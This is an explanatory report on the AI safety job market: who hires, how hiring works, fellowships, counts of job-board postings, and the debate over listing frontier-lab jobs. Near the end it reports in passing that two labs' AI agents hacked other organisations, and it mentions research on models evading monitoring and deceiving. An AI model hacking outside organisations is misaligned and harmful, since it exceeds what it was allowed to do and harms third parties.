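# The AI safety job market: openings, applicants and hiring

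## Who hires for AI safety work and how a hire is made

AI safety work is meant to lower the risk that advanced AI systems cause severe harm, either through misuse or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend and cannot stop. It includes research on how these systems behave, the engineering and security work needed for that research, policy work on what companies and governments should do, and running the organisations involved.

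### Employers and roles

Four kinds of employer hire for AI safety work. One is frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff work beside the people who build and sell the models, so they can study a model before its release. Both groups' salaries come from the same investors and customers.

Nonprofits and think tanks depend mainly on grants. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do without human help and how well they can evade monitoring. GovAI, with offices in London and Washington, studies how governments and companies should govern AI, and Epoch AI collects data on AI progress. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, makes grants to organisations like these and hires staff to decide which to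 fund.

Government institutes test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff get access to several frontier models before release, according to its *Careers* page. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025.

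Universities, the fourth kind of employer, hire professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students for AI safety much as they do for other subjects, through academic posts and research grants.

AI safety jobs fall roughly into research, engineering, policy, information security, operations and fieldbuilding. The line between research and engineering is loose. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers a lot of engineering. It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews. About half of its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning. Policy staff analyse and draft rules for AI. Information security staff protect assets such as model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model,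 which a thief could copy. Operations includes finance, offices and recruitment. Fieldbuilding means bringing new people into the field and training them. People hired for operations, management or programme work are often called generalists.

Two job advertisements show how far these last labels overlap. GovAI's *Hiring Associate* describes a job sending out work tests, chasing the colleagues who grade them and keeping the candidate database accurate, for £74,000 to £85,000 in London or $120,000 to $136,000 in Washington. Most people would call that operations. *Program Talent Manager*, from MATS, a large AI safety research fellowship, describes a more senior version of similar work at $130,000 to $200,000, but the person hired will handle applicants for a training programme, which makes it fieldbuilding. GovAI suggests its post to people one to three years into a first job in administration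 or customer service, while MATS looks for experienced recruiters and programme managers.

### From the decision to the start date

Before an employer can hire, someone has to approve the salary and the headcount (the number of staff a team may have). In a company, the leadership usually decides this and can reverse the decision when priorities change. A nonprofit needs a grant or reserves that will cover the salary for long enough to offer the job in good faith, and a government body needs a budget line and a post at a recognised grade. Once the position is approved, it becomes an opening, meaning a position the employer is trying to fill, whether or not it advertises.

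Employers sometimes find a candidate before they have a job to fill. Coefficient Giving has an expression-of-interest form that anyone may fill in when no suitable job is open. Its recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, writes in *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026) that the organisation has hired several people it first noticed this way and has occasionally created a role for a strong candidate.

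The employer then chooses between a posting and a closed round. A posting is a published advertisement, which may cover one opening, several or none. GovAI's advertisement, for instance, invites expressions of interest on a rolling basis. In a closed round, the employer fills the place without a public posting, from people it already knows or approaches. Many searches combine the two. Coefficient Giving posts on job boards, but its recruiters also search LinkedIn and ask well-connected people for names, and it pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a candidate it hires.

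Government differs most from the other employers at this step. British government departments normally fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, and need an exception from the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, to appoint someone without it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes such a request from UK AISI in 2024. The department argued that the institute had an urgent goal and needed technical skills missing across government. The Commission granted what it calls class approvals, which let the institute appoint a small number of people by exception, provided that the roles and the assessment, including technical and behavioural interviews, stayed within set limits. It raised the number after the institute improved its reporting, and has since offered the arrangement to other bodies.

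Candidates next fill in an application form, which is usually short. UK AISI asks for a CV and a brief written statement for a technical job, and GovAI asks for a CV or a link to a profile, plus answers to a few written questions. Employers then screen the applications to make a first cut. According to Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process*, reviewers read anonymised answers to the form's questions before they look at CVs. At Coefficient Giving, a person reads every application, so that nobody is rejected over a missing keyword. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber and autonomous systems team, AISI may use AI tools to summarise applications and help rank them against the published criteria, but people make every decision.

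After the screen, hiring processes differ. Many employers set a work test, a scored task that resembles the job and takes candidates a matter of hours. Some add a work trial, in which the candidate works with the team for days or weeks, normally for pay, before the employer decides. METR's *Careers* page lists both, though a candidate may face only some of the stages.

| Employer | Tests | Interviews | Work trial |
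|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live coding within the interview, for technical roles | By video; conversational for non-technical roles | None listed |
| METR | Code screen and paid take-home tests | Technical and behavioural | About two days, in person, paid |
| Epoch AI | Paid assessment of a couple of hours | One to three staff members | Two weeks, paid |
| Coefficient Giving | One or two paid work tests | Several staff members, mostly remote | None listed |
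| UK AISI, technical roles | One or two, such as a take-home coding task | Two to four, one with leadership | None listed |

The nonprofits tend to test candidates before the main interviews, and Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI and GovAI all plan to pay candidates for the test. Zealley's reason for testing first is that a good test result is often more informative than an impressive CV or a strong interview. Testing first is a burden on both sides, since one test might take a candidate five hours. Anthropic watches technical candidates write code during the interview and lets them look things up. For non-technical staff, UK AISI relies mainly on interviews and only sometimes adds a presentation or take-home task.

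Employers usually check references late in the process. Coefficient Giving checks them after the interviews and before an offer, while GovAI checks them for everyone it interviews. The offer then sets pay and a start date. UK AISI's offers for technical posts unusually split pay into a civil service base salary and a "technical talent allowance". Anthropic lets people with an offer take time to finish other interview processes. Applicants it rejects get no feedback on their interviews and may normally apply again after 12 months.

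The last step for a foreign candidate is getting permission to work, which also depends on the kind of employer. Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for eligible roles. METR (2026) said in a posting for an infrastructure engineer that it could probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B, a US skilled-worker visa that is exempt from the annual limit most companies face. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some of its roles also require security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

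Hiring times vary widely. MATS dated its advertisement for the talent manager 13 February 2026, gave priority to people who applied by 24 February and wanted the new manager to start by 30 March, 45 days after the advertisement's date. Epoch AI waits a few weeks after the closing date before it sends out the first assessment, and its trial takes another two weeks. The Civil Service Commission says the most sought-after AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in one week. That figure was used to support a request for exemption from slower rules, and it can hardly apply to the nonprofits, since Coefficient Giving can take a week to grade one round of work tests. It may be more accurate for the few people whom several labs want at once.

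### Fellowships

A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid training or research placement. Fellowships play a larger role in AI safety than internships and traineeships do in other professions, because many employers hire from them and some offer little else to beginners. Anthropic, for example, has no internships.

MATS combines study and work. Fellows join a cohort, and each works with a mentor from a lab, a nonprofit or a similar organisation on a research or fieldbuilding project. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a ten-week programme with $5,000 a month for living costs and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. More than 80% of fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months. The programme resembles a short graduate course with a grant, but its selection process resembles hiring. Applicants write answers, sit a 20-minute reasoning test and name two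 referees, and those on the empirical research track may then take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors review the remaining candidates, often with their own interviews and work tests, and a matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants'.

The labs' own programmes pay closer to what a job would, but they differ from employment in some other ways. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes a four-month placement whose pay works out to about $200,000 a year, the top of the range that MATS offered its talent manager. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship in April that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and requires a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. Its fellows have OpenAI mentors but no access to the company's internal systems, so their work is not the same as an OpenAI safety researcher's.

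Getting into these programs takes longer than getting some jobs. Applications for the MATS cohort that starts on 19 January 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, and OpenAI's closed on 3 May for a start on 14 September. Both gaps are about four and a half months, and successful applicants wait at least two months after the deadline to learn the result.

People accept this because a fellowship gives them finished research and a mentor who can vouch for them, which a degree in another subject does not. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its announcement of the autumn cohort put the figure at 80% for those who graduated before 2025, who have had more time to find work. Both figures come from MATS, and neither shows how many of these people would have entered the field without the programme.

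### Job boards

A job board lists vacancies from many employers in one place. The largest for AI safety is run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, and it also covers other global problems. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations and take suggestions from experts and the public. They then decide whether each role would let someone work directly on a problem they consider important, or build skills and connections for doing so later. This normally takes less than a minute when they know the employer and the type of role, but they spend longer on unfamiliar ones and sometimes seek outside advice.

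The employer runs the hire, and the job board has no part in it. A listing means that 80,000 Hours endorses the role, but the endorsement doesn't cover the organisation or its other vacancies. A role's absence from the board means very little, because the staff say they probably miss roles at new organisations, at very large ones with too many vacancies to review, and outside the US and the UK. The board also leaves out closed hiring rounds, since it carries only publicly advertised vacancies.

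### Turning points, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, and AI safety organisations lose a major source of grants.
- November 2023: the UK launches its institute at Bletchley Park, and the US announces one of its own.
- 2024: OpenAI dissolves its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and later its AGI-readiness team. UK AISI begins to hire by exception. In December Anthropic opens its fellowship, with 10 to 15 places.
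- 2025: both governments drop the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In September the US puts a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions.
- 2026: MATS goes to three cohorts a year. On 6 April OpenAI announces its fellowship, hours after a *New Yorker* investigation had reported the end of the two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

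## How many openings there are and for what work

Most figures for the size of the AI safety job market are counts of public job postings, because many openings are not advertised. One posting can represent several openings or none, so the number of postings may be higher or lower than the number of openings. Hires are even harder to count because employers rarely announce them.

A count of openings can measure the postings open on one day (the stock) or those that appear over a year (the flow). In a steady market, the stock equals the flow multiplied by the average time a posting stays up. If 100 postings appear each month and each stays up for six weeks, about 150 are open on any given day, although 1,200 appear over the year. The stock can also grow without more jobs being posted if employers take longer to fill the ones they have.

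### Postings since 2023

The main data series comes from the 80,000 Hours job board, which averaged 63 AI-related postings a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67% (*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 2025). The monthly number climbed through 2023, levelled off in 2024 and then reached a record in January 2025.

The board's staff say they have become better at adding jobs over the years, but a general improvement explains little of this growth. The whole board, which also covers subjects such as global health and climate change, grew by less than 6%, from 5,210 vacancies published in 2023 to 5,498 in 2024 (80,000 Hours, 2025), while the AI-related share rose from about 15% to about 23%. A shift of attention could explain more, since staff who spend more time on AI employers will find more AI jobs.

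Later shifts of this kind were deliberate. In 2025 the staff began to spend somewhat less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare. In July 2026 they stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in those areas, as 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains. AI's share of the board will then rise even if no employer creates a job. The number of AI postings also depends on which frontier-lab jobs the board accepts.

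The board's data also allow a rough estimate for the period after 2024. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026 it carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Subtracting the earlier months leaves the more recent ones:

- 13 March to 31 December 2023: 9.6 months at 63 a month, or about 605 postings.
- 2024: 12 months at 105 a month, or 1,260 postings.
- 1 January 2025 to 9 March 2026: the remaining 1,789 postings, spread over 14.3 months, or about 125 a month.

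That is 1,500 postings a year, about a fifth more than in 2024. The growth is much less certain than the level, because the monthly averages cover "AI-related" jobs, the three-year total covers "AI safety and security", and the two labels may not include the same jobs. If the second category is 10% broader, the board carried about 116 such postings a month in 2024 and 112 a month afterwards, so there was no growth. If it is 10% narrower, the figures are 95 and 138, and growth is close to 50%. Using 63 a month for the whole of 2023 adds a smaller error, because postings were rising and the months from March onwards were probably busier than the average. The data can support little more than a range of 110 to 140 postings a month since January 2025.

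### Skills and employers

The board's staff tag each posting with one or more skills. Many postings have two or three tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Research is the most common tag, on 43% of the 3,654 postings, followed by policy (24.4%), software engineering (20.7%), operations (19.2%) and information security (18.7%). Management appears on 14% and outreach on 6.9%, while data, legal and finance skills each appear on less than 3%. The operations figure is too high because the board filed strategy jobs under operations until mid-2024, and a rough correction lowers it to about 15%.

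"Research" here covers more than experiments on AI models. Of the 1,571 research postings, 414 (about a quarter) also have the policy tag, and another 362 combine research with software engineering. Nearly half of all policy postings also list research skills, as do nearly half of all software engineering postings.

The mix of skills depends heavily on the employer:

| Employer type | Postings, March 2023 to March 2026 | Share of all 3,654 | Most common skills |
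|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 17.7% | Information security 48.7%, software engineering 39.2%, research 37.1% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 12.0% | Research 46.6%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 10.6% | Policy 54.9%, research 48.2%, software engineering 23.6% |
| Universities | 229 | 6.3% | Research 85.6%, policy 22.3%, information security 19.7% |
| Not classified | 1,954 | 53.5% | Not calculated |

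This table sorts employers by crude rules. The lab row covers six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek), and the university row covers any employer with a word such as "university" or "college" in its name. The nonprofit row covers 53 organisations and may leave out lesser-known ones. Together the four types account for 1,700 postings, or 47% of the total. The rest come from employers that fit none of the rules, many of them small companies.

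For this reason, the table doesn't reliably show which type of employer posts the most jobs. It puts labs well ahead of nonprofits, but 80,000 Hours found that nonprofits posted the most AI-related jobs in 2023 and 2024, except for a short period in early 2024 when companies and governments each overtook them. That finding is also biased, because the job board's staff work closely with other nonprofits and may miss good jobs elsewhere. In the same article, 80,000 Hours noted fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the year to early 2025 and more at Google DeepMind.

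The table is more useful for comparing the kinds of work on offer. The six labs posted 314 of the board's 683 information security jobs, or 46%, while most outreach jobs are outside labs and government. UK AISI posted 215 of the 386 public sector jobs, and a third of its postings list software engineering, compared with 11.7% at the other public institutions. Anthropic also posted a large share of the lab jobs, with 253, but its mix of skills is close to that of the six labs as a whole.

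The data include 349 postings for leadership jobs, with titles such as chief, director, head or founder, at 142 organisations. Management is the most common tag, on 52.4% of them, followed by operations on 35.5%, policy on 33.8% and strategy on 27.2%. Only 8.6% have the research tag and 2.9% the software engineering tag. The tags record only a job's main skills, so these low figures don't show that directors need no technical knowledge. Nearly half of the postings lack even the management tag, although most directors presumably manage people.

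The 3,654 postings include some expressions of interest and perhaps some volunteer positions. An employer may have posted one job twice or used one posting to hire several people, and the data don't show how often either happened. Closed hiring rounds are missing, which probably affects senior jobs most. Employers also look for candidates without posting a job. For example, 80,000 Hours ran 491 candidate searches on behalf of hiring managers between 2023 and mid-2025, giving them lists of promising people.

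### Seniority

Most AI-related postings on the 80,000 Hours job board in 2023 and 2024 were for junior people (one to four years of experience) or mid-career people (five to nine years). Postings for these two groups also grew the most. There were fewer postings for beginners and senior people, but 80,000 Hours added that employers often say they would love to hire people with many years of experience and may not advertise those jobs.

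*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026), a much smaller count, suggests worse prospects for newcomers. It found 69 open roles in the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% (about 32) had explicitly senior titles.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) counts a role as open to beginners if its title contains a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the description asks for no more than two years of experience. It counts a title containing "manager", "lead" or "founding" as senior, so a programme manager three years out of university would be grouped with a chief of staff. A plain "Research Engineer" counts as neither, though the 80,000 Hours board could well list the same job as junior.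 Only 11 of the 69 postings gave a minimum number of years, and their median was four, which 80,000 Hours still counts as junior.

The sample is also small and uneven. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 51 of the 69 roles were at three employers. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had 24, the Center for AI Safety had 15, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 12. METR had three. The sample omits GovAI and Redwood Research because their job pages cannot be read automatically, and it does not include fellowships such as MATS. Five more internships at a single employer would have doubled the 6%.

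A one-day count will also show a larger share of senior jobs than a yearly count if senior jobs take longer to fill. Suppose employers post ten senior and ten junior jobs each month, and take four months to fill a senior job but only one month to fill a junior one. On any given day, 40 senior and 10 junior jobs will be open, so 80% of open jobs will be senior, although only half of those posted are. Senior people are hard to find in AI safety, so this bias is likely, but a single day's data can't show how large it is. Closed rounds have the opposite effect, because they keep senior jobs out of both counts.

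One-day counts can also change quickly. The snapshot found five roles at Epoch AI in June, and 80,000 Hours listed nine there in August. Some of the difference may come from how the roles were counted, but at an employer of this size a single hiring round is enough to change the count substantially.

Both sources show that few postings are meant for people with no relevant experience. They differ on how many are meant for people with a little experience, and the 80,000 Hours figures are more convincing on this because they cover two years and many more employers. A person with two or three years of experience has a reasonable number of jobs to apply for, even if the job titles don't include the word "junior".

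### From postings to hires

The number of people already in the field is another way to estimate hiring. An estimate from September 2025 put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other nontechnical work. The estimate was made by listing about 115 organisations and research groups and guessing how many safety staff each has from team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

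Those guesses contain errors in both directions. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10, but one of its researchers counted about 18. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from advanced AI. The total is more likely to be too low than too high, because the lists leave out people who do safety research in ordinary university departments and companies. An earlier version of the estimate, from 2022, gave much lower figures for the same past years, partly because it covered fewer organisations. If the present lists have gaps as large as the old ones did, the true total could be 50% to 100% higher.

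The same data suggest growth of about 21% a year in technical staff and about 30% in nontechnical staff. These rates come from a simple model that assumes every organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it was founded. The model therefore includes growth from new organisations but misses growth at existing ones, and it overstates the field's past size. Growth in recent years was probably faster than these rates.

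A year's hires consist of the people who fill new positions and the people who replace those who leave:

hires per year = workers × (growth rate + turnover rate)

The two growth rates add 126 technical and 150 nontechnical workers a year, about 25% of the estimated workforce of 1,100. Turnover is the share of staff who leave their employer in a year, including those who move to another AI safety organisation, since they also have to be replaced. There is no good turnover figure for the field, so 15% is an assumption. Together, growth and turnover give 1,100 × (0.25 + 0.15), or 440 hires a year. Turnover of 10% would give 385 hires, and 20% would give 495. If the field is twice as large as estimated, it hires about 880 people a year with 15% turnover.

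All these figures are far below the 1,500 postings a year estimated above. Turnover cannot explain the gap, because a field of 1,100 people growing by 25% a year would need 1,500 hires only if it lost more than its entire staff every year.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each count includes. The 3,654 postings came from 540 organisations, nearly five times the number of entries in the staff lists. Anthropic posted 253 jobs in three years, but it has only 40 people on the technical list and is not on the nontechnical one. Many of those postings were for information security, which is included on the job board but may not be counted as AI safety work in the staff lists. UK AISI posted 215 jobs and has 75 people across the two lists.

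The rest of the gap arises because some postings are for fellowships, short contracts or volunteer work, some repeat an earlier posting, and some never lead to a hire. Closed hiring rounds and postings that lead to several hires narrow the gap, so the number of hires per posting could be well above or below the 0.3 that the two estimates imply. The 1,500 postings therefore don't mean that 1,500 new people enter the field each year.

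Records of hires are too incomplete to settle the matter. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a position through its job board in 2024, across all subjects, and thinks the true number may be up to three times that. Even 426 placements would be one for every 13 vacancies on the board that year. Employers also hire people who never used the board, so this ratio doesn't show what share of vacancies they filled. In a later survey of 91 organisations, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, applicants from the board made up about 21% of top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. The survey found about 181 more placements, but 80,000 Hours' placement records also include fellowships, scholarships and volunteer positions.

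The only figure for the number of people in the field in 2026 is much looser. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. She based this on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies. The 2025 lists contain only about 110 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so even a low reading of her estimate would suggest that the lists undercount the labs.

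### Broader counts from 2026

The most recent and largest growth figure comes from LinkedIn, which said on 1 October 2026 that demand for AI safety roles had risen by 91% in a year, as reported in Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. LinkedIn's category includes technical research, policy and building safeguards into products. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) lists examples such as a policy enforcement analyst at Anthropic whose work covers child protection, and a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google. These jobs are closer to protecting the users of an online service than to reducing severe risks from advanced AI.

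The 91% increase may be accurate for that category, but it is weak evidence about the narrower field. The 80,000 Hours data show nothing close to a doubling, although they end in March 2026 and so miss more than half of the year LinkedIn measured. The percentage also can't be converted into a number of jobs without the starting number.

Smaller job sites can inflate the total in a similar way. AI Safety Careers, a site run by one person, listed 504 active roles at one point in 2026, over seven times the number in the snapshot of eight organisations. One was for a "red team analyst", who looks for weaknesses in AI systems, at $15 to $75 an hour. If new jobs appeared at the 80,000 Hours rate of 125 a month, each would have to stay open for four months to produce a list of 504. More likely, the site accepts jobs that 80,000 Hours would not.

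AI safety is a small part of the market for AI work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 1.6 million postings for AI development jobs in the United States between January 2010 and February 2026, an average of about 100,000 a year. The 1,500 postings a year on the 80,000 Hours board, which also covers other countries, equal about 1.5% of that yearly average.

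## Which frontier lab jobs an AI safety job board should list

Any count of AI safety jobs depends on which frontier lab jobs it includes. The labs employ people to reduce the risks of AI while building the systems that create those risks. Since at least 2023, critics have asked 80,000 Hours to remove some lab jobs from its board.

### Three standards and four jobs

A job board could apply any of three standards to a lab job:

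- Role standard: list the job if the work itself reduces risk, whatever else the employer does.
- Career-capital standard: list the job if it builds skills, connections and credentials (together called career capital) that the worker can later use to reduce risk.
- Employer standard: list the job only if the employer as a whole is acceptable.

| Job at a frontier lab | Role standard | Career-capital standard | Employer standard |
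|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | List if the team really works on safety | List | Depends on the lab |
| Information security engineer | List | List | Depends on the lab |
| Policy lobbyist | Depends on what the lab lobbies for | List, despite later conflicts of interest | Depends on the lab |
| General infrastructure engineer | Do not list | List | Depends on the lab |

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a safety research job advertised in 2026 at $295,000 to $445,000. The researcher would protect models from corrupted training data, build tools to interpret AI reasoning and track how far AI was automating OpenAI's own research. That work meets the role standard. Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is harder to judge. According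 to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), training models on people's ratings of their answers has helped developers control them but has arguably also sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

Security engineering jobs have the strongest case for being listed. 80,000 Hours expects security work, unlike communications work, to be useful even at an irresponsible lab, because a stolen model is dangerous whether or not the company that built it was careful.

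A lobbyist's effect depends on what the lab wants from legislators. Lab policy staff contributed to the US executive order on safe AI, but they also help companies write the rules for themselves and their competitors. In November, 80,000 Hours (2026) blamed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a "counterproductive AI bill". A job advertisement rarely names the bills a lobbyist will work on, so a board using the role standard should list the job only if the board's staff know and support the lab's positions.

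Infrastructure engineers build the computing systems a lab uses to train and run its models. Enabling larger training runs probably speeds up AI progress more than any other work, so the job fails the role standard. It easily passes the career-capital standard, but so does almost every other job at a lab, which is that standard's main weakness.

One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers defended taking capabilities jobs. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so the adviser reasoned that one more person adds about 1/6,000 to the work on AI capabilities, while what that person learns could be worth much more to safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. The argument is also weaker for a job board than for one worker, because a board that sent 60 people into capabilities work would add 1% on the same measure.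 The adviser excluded large labs and funders from the argument for a similar reason.

The employer standard excludes all four jobs, including the security job, if OpenAI is unacceptable. Otherwise it excludes none of them, and the staff still need another way to choose among OpenAI's vacancies.

### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI

On 3 July 2024 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, asked 80,000 Hours to remove every OpenAI job. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, gave four main reasons:

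- OpenAI had promised its superalignment team 20% of its computing power, provided much less and then disbanded the team.
- It had widely used agreements that barred people from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed.
- Helen Toner, a former board member, said that chief executive Sam Altman had misled the board several times.
- Former employees said the company was not on course to handle artificial general intelligence safely.

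Besides these claims about the company, the case for delisting depends on two premises, that listing a job gives OpenAI free help with recruitment and that a job board reaches people who know too little about the company to do good there. Raemon accepted that some people might do useful work at OpenAI if they had a clear plan and could resist pressure from colleagues, but thought a job board would not select for them. Raemon would reconsider if Altman left, or if other leaders admitted what had gone wrong and held him accountable.

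Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. But he did not consider a listing an endorsement. About a month earlier, his team had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. He still expected safety staff to do important work there, even if they had little political power.

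Raemon then asked how Barnes could tell a real safety job from an ordinary one with "alignment" in the title, and estimated a 60% chance that one listed research job was mostly capabilities work. Barnes said he judged jobs by their teams and had already rejected some OpenAI jobs that sounded safety-related. He was happy for people to join Alignment Science, which worked on making AI follow human intent, and Preparedness, which tracked catastrophic risks. He would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or if its stated goal moved away from safety.

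Raemon objected that this trusted OpenAI's descriptions too much, since the company might be dishonest, vague or sincerely mistaken. The objection is fair, but Barnes did name evidence that outsiders can check. His test is slow, and it can't show whether the company uses the research it publishes.

Barnes had described the older listings as "more tangentially safety-related", but a commenter called Remmelt showed that the earlier policy was broader. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. His 2023 career advice praised labs for offering skills, contacts and a good credential. Remmelt complained by email in May 2023 and in public in early 2024, and the staff removed one job each time.

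80,000 Hours had used the career-capital standard for lab jobs, but in mid-2024 it moved to something close to the role standard for OpenAI. It also changed its general advice. Koehler (2024) introduced the revised *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* on the forum and wrote that the staff had decided in May to revise it because events had made them more concerned about working at these companies.

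### Arguments over listing lab jobs

Supporters of listing often start from replaceability. A lab will fill its vacancies anyway, they argue, so it is better that someone who cares about safety gets the job. The effect of a listing can be written as:

effect = chance that the listing changes who is hired × (good done by that person − good done by the person they replace)

For an infrastructure job, the term in brackets may be negative, because a better engineer speeds up capabilities more. 80,000 Hours adds that an offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate. It also says that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talent. If labs are short of talent, an extra applicant may add to the total work done rather than replace someone else.

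On alignment jobs, Elizabeth, a commenter, doubted that anyone able to do good safety work at OpenAI would need a job board to hear of the company. Jeff Kaufman, who supported listing roles at flawed employers, agreed, and concluded that such a listing did little good but also little harm. Elizabeth made an exception for security specialists, who might not think of applying to OpenAI. A listing is therefore most likely to help with security jobs, which are also the easiest to defend on other grounds.

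Some defenders of listing hope that safety-minded employees will change a lab's decisions from inside. This justifies a listing only if staff have some influence and people hired through the board can use it without adopting the company's views. Raemon pointed to two waves of safety staff who had left OpenAI, and guessed that only about one in 200 people in the effective altruism community had the skills to make joining worth considering. But we can't learn much from the departures about people who stayed and found their work useful. JackM, a commenter, replied that even a small chance of changing OpenAI could be worth more than success elsewhere. 80,000 Hours advises against making influence a main reason for taking a job, which is sensible because security work and published research can be useful without it.

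The objection about legitimacy applies even to a job that does good, because readers may take a listing as approval of the lab. That may help the lab recruit for other teams or look safer than it is. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would see 80,000 Hours' listings as approval, but said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% did. Nobody in the discussion produced such a survey. His view is plausible because the board is selective. 80,000 Hours told the forum that its staff reviewed 20,000 vacancies in 2019 and posted 1,000.

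Labs want a reputation for safety. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* found that OpenAI advertised several jobs communicating its safety work to the public in the summer of 2026. This doesn't show that a listing on a specialist board adds much to that reputation, and Ben Millwood doubted that anyone at OpenAI would worry much about a delisting. Geoffrey Miller wanted the movement to stigmatise all work at AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow them down. A board could not join that campaign while advertising the companies' jobs, but the campaign would also discourage people from taking security jobs that even many critics consider useful.

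80,000 Hours compromised by listing OpenAI jobs with a warning label. By 5 July 2024, the note on these listings said that it recommended those specific jobs but not necessarily others at the company. On 8 August, staff changed "recommend" to "post", pointed to "concerns about doing harm", and added a warning about OpenAI's treatment of employees. Oliver Habryka wanted much blunter text that compared working at OpenAI to reducing harm from inside a tobacco company. He thought of 80,000 Hours as a rating agency, which has to be able to give bad ratings.

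Elizabeth argued that a warning could make a job look more attractive, because readers would assume the board had a good reason to list something so risky. Readers may also miss the warning, as one commenter did in late July. Yonatan, who had complained that people mistook every listing for a high-impact job, wrote in September 2023 that changes to the board had mostly solved the problem. In 2024, however, Yonatan advised 80,000 Hours to stop relying on disclaimers. The staff track which jobs users click on, so they could show a warning to half of users and compare the two groups' clicks. Cotton-Barratt proposed a separate section for jobs at employers that 80,000 Hours does not endorse, which would be harder to overlook than a warning.

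Critics also disagreed over whether Anthropic should get the same treatment as OpenAI. Raemon opposed listing either company but considered the case against Anthropic weaker, and thought warnings might be enough for it. In 2024 there were good reasons to treat them differently. OpenAI had broken a public promise and threatened to take back equity employees had already earned, while Anthropic's 2023 policy on managing catastrophic risks seemed to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But 80,000 Hours noted that all the labs face the same commercial pressure, which pushes them to behave more alike.

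By late 2026 the gap between the two companies looked smaller in some respects. Both had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organisations, and 80,000 Hours criticised them together over legislation, "dubious firings" and clauses restricting staff. This is a reason to judge both by the same written criteria, though the results may differ. Written criteria would also help with a conflict of interest that 80,000 Hours discloses. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president.

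### The policy in 2025 and 2026

The board's current rules combine the role and career-capital standards. In its FAQ, 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why it may list a job at a harmful employer: the work does good, builds skills, or lets someone improve the organisation. It advises readers almost never to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm. It also advises them to take a harmless job at a harmful employer only if it is significantly better than their other options, because the work could change their values or signal support for the employer.

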